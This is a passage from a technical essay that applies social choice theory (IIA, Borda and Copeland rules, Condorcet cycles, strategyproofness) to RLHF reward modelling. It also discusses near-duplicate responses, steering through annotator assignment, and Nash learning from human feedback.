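If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, the proof above still applies, but every share becomes 1 or 0. A response's average is then the proportion of other responses that it beats by majority, and ranking by this average is the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats both of the others, so it comes first with or without C. More generally, a response that beats every other by majority stays first when any of the others are removed.

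That is an improvement in one sense, but it comes from deleting the minority's votes, and IIA still fails. Suppose A beats B, B beats both C and D, and both C and D beat A. The Copeland rule puts B above A because B has two wins and A has one. Without C and D, it puts A above B. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares training losses by the voting rules they resemble. Every loss or rule in that comparison fails IIA, including the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' pairwise choices.

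Bradley–Terry training always favours the majority's choice when it compares only one pair, but it may not do so when it ranks all the options. In our example, a developer who tests the method only on A against B will see it respect the majority and may expect the same of the full ranking.

### Near-duplicate responses

The effect of C depends on how often developers draw it. If C makes up a share $c$ of the responses in $D$, B's Borda score exceeds A's by $0.5c - 0.1$, so B comes first if C is more than a fifth of the pool and A comes first if it is less. With one copy of each response, C is a third of the pool and B wins. If the model generating the responses phrases A in three ways, B in three ways and C in only one, C is a seventh of the pool and A wins. This assumes that annotators are indifferent between paraphrases, so the extra copies add no information about what anyone wants.

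Voting theorists call such copies clones and have long known that they can change the outcome of a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models make this problem worse because a model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses. Developers can easily delete exact copies, but near-copies are harder to find.

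Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if, when a response close enough to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal rewards and no existing response's reward changes by more than a chosen small amount. They prove that standard training fails this test. To fix this, they weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

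In a toy case from the paper, the possible responses fill a square and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy is added close to one of the corners with weight 0.375, that corner and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two corners fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. If all responses counted equally, the crowded corner's share would have risen from a third to a half. The paper proves that training with these weights is robust to approximate clones, provided that annotators' rewards change only gradually with distance.

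One experiment compared the standard reward model with the weighted method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Both methods were tested on datasets with and without extra near-copies of descriptions. The standard reward model rated romance highest on the original data, but art highest when the near-copies were included. Under the weighted method, the average rewards for the three topics barely changed.

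This experiment shows that clones can change what a reward model favours, but not that they often do, because it used simulated annotators and deliberately added the clones. The paper acknowledges that ordinary answers to this prompt may not divide so sharply by topic, and it leaves open how common near-duplicates are in real datasets.

The remedy also depends on the developer's choice of an embedding, a distance measure and the space of possible responses over which to compute the weights. In the Paris experiment that space was a high-dimensional cube, and the results were similar with other choices. But an embedding might place "take two tablets" close to "take twenty tablets". Annotators will not value the two similarly, so the proof's condition fails, and the method reduces the weight of both as if one were redundant.

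The weighting does not restore IIA either. It ranks responses by a Borda score in which the weights replace $D$, so in the five-annotator example the winner still depends on whether C has more than a fifth of the weight. However, C's share now comes from a stated definition of similarity instead of an accident of sampling. That seems worth having, as long as the developer publishes the definition.

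### Steering the result with honest labels

Someone can change the ranking deliberately through sampling, as well as by accident. In the five-annotator example, whoever decides how often C appears decides whether A or B comes first, even though every label is sincere. Such choices need not be malicious. According to Stanford's textbook, annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial outputs, which changes the voting rule that the training implements. Annotators can exploit the same weakness by burying a strong rival of the response they want (ranking it insincerely low).

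Whoever runs the data collection also decides who judges which responses. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies this power on its own. In its opening example, Alice is more likely than Bob to label responses about health unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to label political ones unsafe. Each has time to label one response. Giving Alice the health response and Bob the political one makes an unsafe label more likely on both responses than the opposite assignment would. Under either assignment, each person labels one response, each response gets one label, and both people answer truthfully.

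The experiments used existing datasets in which people had judged many items each, and simulated a collector who could use only some of those judgments. The first dataset, DICES, contains judgments of whether an AI's side of a conversation is safe. In the basic design, 104 people each judged three of 104 items, and each item received three judgments. The collector knew how each person had judged 100 other items and used this to predict which items each person would label unsafe. The collector then chose the assignment of people to items with the most predicted unsafe labels, keeping everyone's workload, the number of judgments per item and the gender balance on each item fixed. A small language model then learned from the real judgments of the people assigned.

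This model flagged more new conversations as unsafe than models trained on six assignments that ignored people's past judgments. The increase was 63 percentage points on one split of the data and 5 on another. Two designs with 144 people gave increases of 9 and 6 points, though the uncertainty interval for the 6-point increase included zero. In an earlier comparison on the first split, the share flagged was 72%, compared with 16% for two neutral assignments.

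So the effect can be huge or slight, and the results don't let us predict which it will be for a new dataset. Some of the variation is unrelated to steering. In the largest design, models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions.

The second dataset, 48 people's ratings of how hazardous road videos look, gives steadier evidence. The collector tried to push scores both ways. On a 100-point scale, the upward assignment raised the trained model's scores by 3.6 points and the downward one lowered them by 3.5, leaving a gap of 7.0 points between the two models. The gap vanished when the experimenters kept each person's history but shuffled which past video went with which past deviation from the predicted rating. Knowing who is harsh in general therefore doesn't help when workloads are fixed, and the collector needs to know which kinds of content each person judges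 harshly.

The experimenters then fixed half of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments and let the collector choose the rest. This cut the gap from 7.0 points to 2.8 without reducing the number of judgments. Requiring each person to judge a set mix of content also narrowed the gap on the videos but did not measurably help on the conversations.

People in these experiments judged one item at a time, so the results do not directly concern the Borda score or IIA. A theorem in the same paper does cover comparisons. Its construction has three responses and 27 people, each with a fixed ranking, who split 15 to 12 on every pair. Each person answers only one of the three possible comparisons, and each pair gets nine answers. A collector who knows the rankings and chooses who answers which comparison can produce any pattern of majorities, including a reversal of all three or a cycle.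 On a reversed pair, the recorded vote is 6 to 3 against the response that most of the group prefers.

The construction relies on narrow majorities. If 23 of the 27 agreed on a pair, no selection of nine answers could reverse the majority. So the danger is greatest on prompts where people are closely divided, which is also where the choice of aggregation rule matters most.

### Whether the condition deserves to be kept

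The usual argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin illustrates this with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. In it, 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. If each voter names one candidate, Trump wins with 40% because Kasich and Rubio split the votes of the 60% who prefer Kasich to Trump. A rule that satisfied IIA would have to rank Kasich against Trump as if Rubio's supporters had put Rubio last, and then Kasich would win.

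Maskin thinks that IIA goes further than this purpose requires, because it also stops a rule from using evidence about how strongly people feel. An outsider may know how someone ranks $x$, $y$ and $z$ but not how much they like each. If the three are exchangeable, meaning that the outsider had no reason to treat any of them differently before seeing the ranking, then the expected utility gap between $x$ and $y$ is larger when $z$ lies between them than when it does not. For any three utility levels, high, middle and low, the gap runs from high to low if $z$ is between $x$ and $y$, but only from high to middle if $z$ is at the bottom. Exchangeability makes both arrangements equally likely for every such triple, so the inequality also holds on average.

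Of the five annotators, two prefer B to A and rank C in between, while three prefer A to B and rank C last. For illustration, we can assume that each person's utilities are independent draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected gap between neighbours in a ranking of three is then ¼, and the gap between top and bottom is ½. Choosing B over A would give the two who prefer B an expected total gain of 1 and the three who prefer A an expected total loss of ¾. B is the better choice on this evidence, if we may add up different people's utilities. If everyone ranks C last, the sums are ½ for B and ¾ for A, so A is better. The Borda count picks the better option in both cases, which no rule that obeys IIA could do.

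Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. It requires the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ to stay the same between two profiles only when each person ranks the two the same way in both and puts the same number of alternatives between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this and a few mild conditions, such as treating voters alike and alternatives alike. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by also requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the result too much. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies different rules that also satisfy the weaker form of IIA, so the other conditions are needed too.

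This is a strong reply to the claim that violating IIA is irrational, but it is less convincing as a defence of RLHF, where responses may be near copies of one another. All five annotators rank C directly below B. We would also see this if C were a slightly clumsier copy of B, and then its place between B and A would not be evidence of how much the two dissenters prefer B. Exchangeability rules this out by assuming that C is as likely to resemble A as B. Maskin defends the assumption by noting that a society often adopts its rule before it knows what the alternatives will be. Developers also choose a training method before they know the prompts, but by the time they fit the reward model they have the responses and can often tell that one is a paraphrase of another.

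The number of responses in between also depends on which responses the model generated. Consider an annotator who prefers a full answer to a refusal. Their contribution to the difference between the two Borda scores is the probability that a response drawn from $D$ falls between the two in their ranking, plus half the probability that it is one of the two. Their preference appears strong if the model writes many partial answers, but may appear weaker if it writes only refusals and full answers of varying quality. Developers often draw new responses from the model during training, so the measure can change partway through.

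RLHF usually fails even the weaker condition. Maskin's condition counts the alternatives ranked between $x$ and $y$, whereas Bradley–Terry training weights each alternative by how often developers draw it. Two profiles with the same number of responses between $x$ and $y$ can therefore produce different collective rankings of the pair, because a response common in the data lies between them in one profile and a rare response does in the other. Stanford's textbook lists the weaker condition among the properties of the Borda count, but a reward model shares that property only if every response is equally likely to be drawn for comparison.

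The weaker condition also protects against the wrong problem here. It excludes spoilers in Maskin's sense, where a candidate changes the result between two others because some voters rank that candidate first instead of last. This kind of vote splitting arises when each voter can back only one candidate, a limit that annotators comparing pairs don't face. In the five-annotator example, C changes the result without being anyone's first choice, and the weaker condition allows this.

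A third response, C, can affect how A and B are ranked in two ways, and it seems best to judge them separately. First, annotators' opinions of C are sometimes evidence about A and B, which full IIA would require ignoring. Second, the ranking can depend on how many copies of C a model produced or how often someone chose to show it, neither of which is evidence of what anyone wants. Developers can limit this second influence while keeping the Borda count by fixing how they draw and assign comparisons before seeing any judgments, and publishing the rule. This loses some accuracy, because a fixed rule cannot follow the model's latest outputs as closely.

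They could also ask annotators directly how strongly they prefer one response to another, instead of inferring it from C. But if they then rescale each person's ratings to run from that person's worst response to their best, third responses matter again.

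## Unanimity and transitivity in a learned reward

Bradley–Terry training satisfies unanimity when every response can have its own reward, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model computes all its rewards from one set of parameters, which lets it score responses that nobody has judged. Because the parameters are shared, the model can violate unanimity by giving a response a lower reward than another response that everyone likes less.

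In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues prove this for linear rewards, where a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Each time an annotator prefers $y$ to $z$, training adds a loss of $\ell(r(z)-r(y))$, where $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^t)$ for Bradley–Terry training. The theorem applies to any $\ell$ that is strictly convex, or convex and nondecreasing, as long as some gap between the two rewards gives a lower loss than a tie. For any such loss, there are responses and annotators for which the best-fitting linear reward reverses a unanimous preference. The annotators' own preferences are linear in the same features, so any one annotator's weights would give a linear reward that respects the unanimous preference.

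### How other comparisons outweigh a unanimous one

The original counterexample uses six responses, three of them near copies of the other three, but Hollender and Kraiczy observe that four are enough. The version below has three annotators and four responses, each scored for detail and warmth. The last column gives the best-fitting linear Bradley–Terry rewards, with C's reward set to 0.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted reward |
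|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 200 | 0.87 |
| B | 200 | 200 | 0.54 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 99 | 101 | −0.001 |

Two annotators like both qualities and give warmth twice the weight of detail, so they rank the responses A, B, D, C. The third dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth, and ranks them D, C, B, A. All three prefer D to C, but D gets the lower reward. (The first two annotators need the extra weight on warmth. As Nasipuri and colleagues note, the published proof gives an incorrect set of weights at this point, which is easy to correct.)

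The annotators split two to one on the other five pairs. Taken alone, each of these pairs would fit best with a gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, in favour of the majority's choice. They cannot all have that gap, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The best compromise makes the three gaps 0.87, 0.33 and 0.54.

A and B differ only in detail, so the gap between them must come from the weight on detail, which is about 0.0033 per point. B has 100 points more than C on both detail and warmth. Detail accounts for 0.33 of the gap between B and C, and a weight of 0.0021 per point on warmth accounts for the rest. D has one point less detail than C and one point more warmth. Because warmth has the smaller weight, D comes out 0.0012 behind C.

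The unanimous votes for D over C favor a higher weight on warmth, but only weakly. Raising the weight by 0.002 would put D ahead of C by less than 0.001, while widening the lead of A and B over C and D by about 0.2. The third annotator disagrees with that lead, so widening it worsens the fit more than correcting the order of D and C improves it. Halpern and colleagues find that a comparison has more influence on the fit if many others point in the same direction, or if its two responses have very different features. The comparison of D and C has neither property, and its unanimity does not make up for that.

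This result depends on disagreement about the other pairs. If all three annotators had the same ranking, training could keep scaling up the weights, and the loss would approach zero only if every pair were in the right order. Split votes prevent this because large reward gaps on disputed pairs increase the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the effect to a budget that limits the size of the weights. Capping the weights directly has a similar effect, and Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which such a cap reverses a preference even with a single annotator.

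D and C are nearly the same response, and a reversal of 0.0012 would hardly change a policy. But the reversal can be larger. If annotators judged each of the other pairs ten times as often as they judged C against D, D could differ from C by ten points on both features and still rank below C.

The example also violates pairwise majority consistency. If the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking and the reward model can produce that ranking, this condition requires it to do so. Here the majority's ranking is A, B, D, C. Ge and colleagues prove that the same losses fail this condition, but the failure can also occur without shared parameters. In the earlier example with five annotators, every response had its own reward, and Bradley–Terry training still put B above A even though three of the five preferred A.

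### Larger reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing linear rewards with polynomials of any fixed degree still does not guarantee unanimity, even with two features and three annotators who value both. Their construction needs $d(d+1)+2$ responses for degree $d$, so four for a linear reward and 14 for a cubic. It places the responses so that their ideal rewards all lie on one simple function, which ranks one pair of responses against the annotators' unanimous preference. With that many points, no other polynomial of the same degree fits as well, so the extra flexibility cannot correct the ranking. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, given suitable limits on the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

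In these theorems, the size of the reward model is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen to make it violate unanimity. If the responses are fixed first, a large enough model can give each one its own reward and satisfy unanimity on them. The theorems therefore show that no fixed size guarantees unanimity for every set of responses, but they don't show how often a large reward model trained on ordinary data violates it.

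### Repairs

Training on the majority's choice for each pair is the simplest repair, and it secures pairwise majority consistency. However, Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity. Their example has four features, five annotators and nine responses. Eight responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. The ninth has a value of one fifth on every feature, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so it ranks above the ninth. Whichever response that is, the same majorities could have come from five annotators who all prefer the ninth response to it, and a rule that uses only majorities cannot rule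 this out.

In their comparison of losses, An and colleagues say that both Bradley–Terry and majority-based rules satisfy unanimity, which is correct only if each response can have its own reward. The same caution applies to their smooth versions of the Copeland and Kemeny rules, which match the original rules when the reward model is flexible enough to express the winning ranking.

Ge and colleagues' own repair builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. It fills first place with the first response in Copeland order that some linear reward can put on top while ranking every unanimous pair correctly. It then fills second place the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continues down the list. The resulting weights satisfy unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. They also put a response first if most annotators do, and a winner never loses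 first place because someone ranked it higher.

The method requires the majority's choice, or an estimate of it, on every pair of responses, and the number of optimisation problems to solve can grow with the square of the number of responses. It also requires that some linear reward respect all the unanimous preferences at once. Such a reward always exists if each annotator's preferences are linear in the features, but real preferences may not be.

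Nasipuri and colleagues remove this last requirement. They add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that orders every unanimous pair correctly and follows the majority on other pairs, except any they drop to break cycles. A single linear program solves this for any data. But the corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer must score new responses with the linear part alone, and some violations return. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong.

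They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. Groups of five people had each ranked four AI-written statements about a question. Each test combined 500 questions and used only the linear part of the reward, which had 768 features. These are the shares of pairs that it put in the wrong order:

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
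|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| With the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

So violations of unanimity do happen with real preferences, on about one unanimous pair in 45. Parameter sharing must be the cause, because separate rewards would produce none. On other majority pairs, the much higher rate comes both from parameter sharing and from the reward following Borda scores instead of majorities, which even separate rewards would do. The experiment did not measure how much each contributes. The rates also imply that about a quarter of all pairs were unanimous, so agreement is common in groups of five, even if it is rare in large pools. The experiment counted errors on the same pairs it used for fitting, so it does not show whether the repaired rewards also do better on new statements.

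Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the data. Each comparison has a direction in feature space, from the rejected response to the preferred one, and a length. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions equally and have equal lengths. An annotator's contribution to the loss then depends only on the size of the reward's weights and the angle between those weights and the annotator's own. If the reward ranked a pair against the annotators' unanimous preference, we could rotate its weights to reduce this angle for every annotator, and the loss would fall. The best-fitting linear reward must therefore respect unanimity, even on pairs that nobody has compared. The proof requires at least two annotators with different tastes.

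A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before training. In the example with detail and warmth, this alone puts D back above C, and it does not force the developer to give up any other condition on Arrow's list. Covering all directions is harder and may require new comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not yet know how many. They also present no experiments. If written principles replace annotators, violating unanimity could mean giving the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

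Pairwise majority consistency fails even with perfectly uniform data, but whether it is desirable is less clear. If annotators split into two camps with different weights, the condition requires the reward to adopt the larger camp's weights entirely, even when the split is 51% to 49%. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that a compromise between the two sets of weights is often better.

### When majority preferences form a cycle

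If majorities form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, so pairwise majority consistency requires nothing, but a reward model still ranks the responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so it is enough to check for cycles of three.

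Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each Borda score below is the average share of annotators who prefer that response to each of the other two. The RLHF column assumes a separate reward for each response, $\beta = 0.1$, and a base model that gives the three equal probability.

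| Response | Borda score | RLHF policy | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 33% | 50% |
| B | 0.55 | 65% | 20% |
| C | 0.425 | 2% | 30% |

RLHF favours B, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B. Choosing A or C would have the same problem, since a majority prefers another option to each of them. The Borda count ranks the options by average support, which is defensible, but the resulting rewards don't show that the majority preferences formed a cycle. B's reward is 0.07 higher than A's, and the gap could be the same if annotators had been almost indifferent between them.

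A maximal lottery keeps the cycle in view by choosing at random. Let the margin of one response over another be the share of annotators who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. A has a margin of 0.3 over B, B has 0.5 over C, and C has 0.2 over A. We want probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ for which no response has an advantage over the lottery on average. In a cycle of three, this means that the lottery exactly ties with each of them:

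$$0.2\,p_C - 0.3\,p_B = 0, \qquad 0.3\,p_A - 0.5\,p_C = 0, \qquad 0.5\,p_B - 0.2\,p_A = 0$$

The solution is $p_A = 0.5$, $p_B = 0.2$ and $p_C = 0.3$. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A has the highest probability because C, the response that beats it, loses heavily to B.

### Nash learning as a game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, aims for this lottery without calculating it directly. Instead of a reward model, developers train a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Because it gives no response a score of its own, it can represent a cycle. They then set up a game in which two policies each generate a response and the one whose response people prefer wins. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that policy $\pi$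 wins against policy $\pi'$, the method looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent. In the example, always answering B wins only 35% of the time against always answering A, and always answering A wins 40% of the time against always answering C. The lottery wins half the time against every opponent, and no policy can guarantee more, because it could always face a copy of itself. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are each the best reply to the other. Halpern and colleagues note that for one prompt with a finite list of responses, the solution is exactly the maximal lottery.

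Real prompts have too many possible responses for this calculation, so developers use self-play. The model generates responses, the preference model compares them with those of an opponent built from the model's current or earlier versions, and training makes responses like the winners more likely. As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps each policy close to the base model. The penalised game has a single equilibrium, somewhere between the lottery and the base model's behaviour. Nash learning also has the best worst-case welfare guarantee possible with anonymous comparisons.

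Choosing at random is awkward in an election, where one draw determines who governs everybody for years. A language model already draws its responses from a probability distribution, so nobody has to build anything new to carry out the lottery. It also answers similar prompts for very many people, so no single draw matters much. If it follows the lottery, about half of those people get A, a fifth get B and the rest get C.

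Giving up a transitive ranking has other disadvantages. A reward model can score a single response, which makes it easy to pick the best of a hundred or to reject anything below a threshold. A preference model can only compare responses with each other, and there may be no best one if they form a cycle. These disadvantages are worth accepting only if cycles are common enough to matter.

### How often majorities cycle

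Three responses can be strictly ranked in six ways, so a population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew these sets of shares uniformly at random, and about 6% produced a cycle. They prove that, for any fixed number of annotators that is at least three, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability that one response beats all the others by majority falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses with three annotators, and closer to $1/n$ with many annotators.

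They conclude that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion because of how it generates annotators' rankings. In one version, every ranking is equally likely, so the population is evenly split on every pair. In the other, each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$ within fixed bounds, and each annotator fills a ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. An annotator then prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the majorities of the whole population never form a cycle. Cycles arise because a fixed number of annotators is an imperfect sample, and with enough responses, some of its accidental majorities will form a cycle. If the weights all differ, recruiting enough annotators for the same responses would remove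 these cycles. If every ranking is equally likely, cycles can appear however many annotators there are, but only because the population is evenly split and has no majorities for a larger sample to reveal. The cycles don't reflect what most people in the population want in either case, so they are a poor reason to randomise.

Cycles in a whole population require a pattern of tastes like the one in the example above, and there is little evidence about how common that pattern is among human annotators. Most published counts measure other things, such as inconsistency within a single judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, includes a test of AI judges in which GPT-4o's choices violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. These rates don't show how often Condorcet cycles occur, because a cycle can arise even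 when every individual is perfectly consistent.

Model evaluation offers a closer parallel, with metrics as the voters and models as the alternatives. *Beyond Arrow* found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The search covered every set of three from six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length, so there were many chances to find one. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports a small case study with no cycles, in which one model beat every other. It suggests that cycles are more likely with more models, more varied abilities and a wider range of tasks. By that reasoning, cycles should be more likely among responses to an open-ended request than among answers to a factual question.

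Some developers remove cycles before training, so finished datasets may understate how often cycles occur. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on training a family of reward models, lists three common sources of cycles: near ties between answers that differ in style, subjective tasks with several good answers, and annotator groups with conflicting preferences. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to comparisons in a cycle that contradict a trusted reward model. That makes sense for near ties, but it suppresses real disagreement when groups conflict. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters cycles out of AI feedback on the assumption that they are mostly random error, and acknowledges that this can discard valid preferences when the assumption is wrong.

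To tell whether a preference cycle comes from noise or from opposed tastes, developers could collect repeated judgments on the same three responses from a large group. A cycle from noise should disappear or change direction as judgments accumulate, while one from opposed tastes should persist.

### Objections to randomised answers

Even when majority preferences really do form a cycle, a majority would have preferred another response to whichever one the lottery draws. This limits what randomising can achieve, but it is not a reason to prefer RLHF, because the same is true of any fixed response.

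People also expect similar treatment for similar requests. Nobody minds if two users who ask for a short poem get different ones, and Halpern and colleagues note that variety can be valuable in creative work. Randomly giving two users different advice about the same legal problem is harder to defend. On questions with a correct answer, cycles are more likely to be noise, in which case the lottery would give some people a worse answer for no reason.

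Randomising also fails when one of the options is a refusal, because a user who dislikes the first answer can ask again. If a model gives some risky answer 20% of the time, a user who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting it at least once. A developer who thinks the answer should be hard to obtain therefore has to rule it out entirely.

A response can lose support and still gain probability. Suppose 10% of annotators in the example switch from B, C, A to C, B, A. The majority for B over C drops from 75% to 65%, and the other majorities stay the same. The lottery becomes 37.5% A, 25% B and 37.5% C, which gives B a higher probability than before. Probability can also shift because of a tiny difference in quality. If everyone finds a light rewording of B even very slightly better than B, all of B's probability moves to the rewording. This does no harm here, since users get much the same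 answer, but it shows that the lottery, like the Borda count, takes no account of how much better one response is than another.

Finally, a maximal lottery protects minorities less than its randomness suggests. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they also prove that, without a KL penalty or ties, it randomises only if no response beats all the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but Nash learning always gives a fourth, which beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. In the earlier pet owner case, the 40% who preferred the list of methods would never get it, because two responses cannot form a cycle.

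## Strategic voting by annotators and users

So far we have assumed that people report their true preferences. But an annotator who understands the aggregation rule may get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others report.

The maximal lottery is not strategyproof. In the earlier example of a cycle, 10% of annotators switched their ranking from B, C, A to C, B, A, and the lottery then chose A less often and B and C more often. Annotators who only pretended to switch would have gained, because they like A least.

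In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that nearly every rule that picks one winner from people's rankings has this weakness. If at least three responses can win and people may have any ranking, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one annotator's favourite among the possible winners always wins. The result can be derived from Arrow's theorem by using a strategyproof rule to build a collective ranking. A ranks above B if A wins when both are moved to the top of everyone's ranking, without changing which of the two each person prefers. Strategyproofness ensures that these comparisons form a ranking that satisfies unanimity and IIA, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator.

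Language models draw their responses at random, and slightly more rules are strategyproof when rules can use chance. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking alone or chooses only between two fixed responses. If the rule must also pick any response that everyone ranks first, it must be random dictatorship, which draws one annotator at random and outputs that person's favourite. Annotators gain nothing by lying to this rule, because their report matters only if they are drawn, and then the rule outputs whatever they named.

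These theorems show that there are situations in which someone could gain by lying. They don't show how often such situations arise, or whether anyone in them has a motive to lie, knows which lie would work, and has enough influence to change the outcome.

### Burying a rival response

RLHF ranks responses by Borda score, and Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that this can give annotators a reason to misreport. In the earlier example with five annotators, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A first place earns 2 Borda points and a second place earns 1, so B wins by 7 points to 6. Two of A's supporters can make A win by burying B, which means falsely ranking it below C. The policy rows below assume $\beta = 0.1$ and a base model that gives the three responses equal probability.

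| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points, all honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Borda points, two bury B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| RLHF policy, all honest | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| RLHF policy, two bury B | 93% | 6% | 0.4% |

Each liar misreports a single comparison, which doesn't involve A. Because RLHF violates IIA, someone asked only about B and C can still help A by giving a false answer.

Burying can also backfire. If all three of A's supporters do it, the other two annotators can respond by claiming that C is their favourite. C then wins with 7 points to A's 6 and B's 2, a result those two annotators prefer to a win for A. But all five annotators prefer B to C, so a Borda count of their honest rankings would never put C above B. The false rankings therefore also make the result violate unanimity.

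People can safely bury a rival response, meaning rank it lower than they sincerely would, only if they know roughly how others will answer and which responses can't beat their favourite.

### Motive, knowledge and influence

Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a set of scores instead of a single winner. Having many alternatives does make it harder to know which lie would help. Using scores offers less protection, because a dishonest label always moves the reward a little, while a vote in an election changes the outcome only if it decides the winner. If 1,000 annotators compare two responses and split evenly, one annotator switching sides moves the fitted reward gap by only 0.004, but with $\beta = 0.1$ this raises the favoured response's probability from 50% to 51%.

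A paid labeller usually has little stake in how the finished model behaves and good reason to satisfy whoever checks the work. Employers can include questions with known answers or repeat a question to test for consistency. These checks catch carelessness better than strategic misreporting, because contested prompts have no known answer and a labeller who misreports deliberately can do so consistently. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that labellers might misreport to reinforce narratives they favour, but report no actual case. There seems to be no public evidence that paid labellers do this.

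The evidence of unintended distortion is stronger. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets biases the results instead of cancelling out. Removing the least consistent annotators shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Dai and Fleisig think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are perhaps more common problems than strategic annotators.

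Ordinary users have more reason than annotators to care about a model's answers, and some may care what it tells other people about, for example, an election. But they don't choose which pairs of responses they see, and they don't know what everyone else has picked. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies ChatGPT's comparison mode, in which a user occasionally sees two responses and is asked which is better. Users have no obligation to answer carefully, and the developer can't easily check answers to questions that users wrote themselves.

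Cai and Li solve this by generating the two responses with models of different strength. If a share $p$ of the whole population would prefer the stronger model's response, a user picks it with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta\,(p - \tfrac12)$, where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone whose choices follow the population's. The method estimates each user's $\eta$ from their past choices and discards the labels of users with low values.

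This model accounts for carelessness but not deliberate lies. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of the time on average, and a fully attentive user votes against their real preference on one prompt in twenty, always on the same political topic. They will pick the stronger model 68% of the time, which corresponds to an attentiveness of 0.9, so a filter would almost certainly keep their labels. As with paid labellers, evidence on whether users behave this way seems to be lacking.

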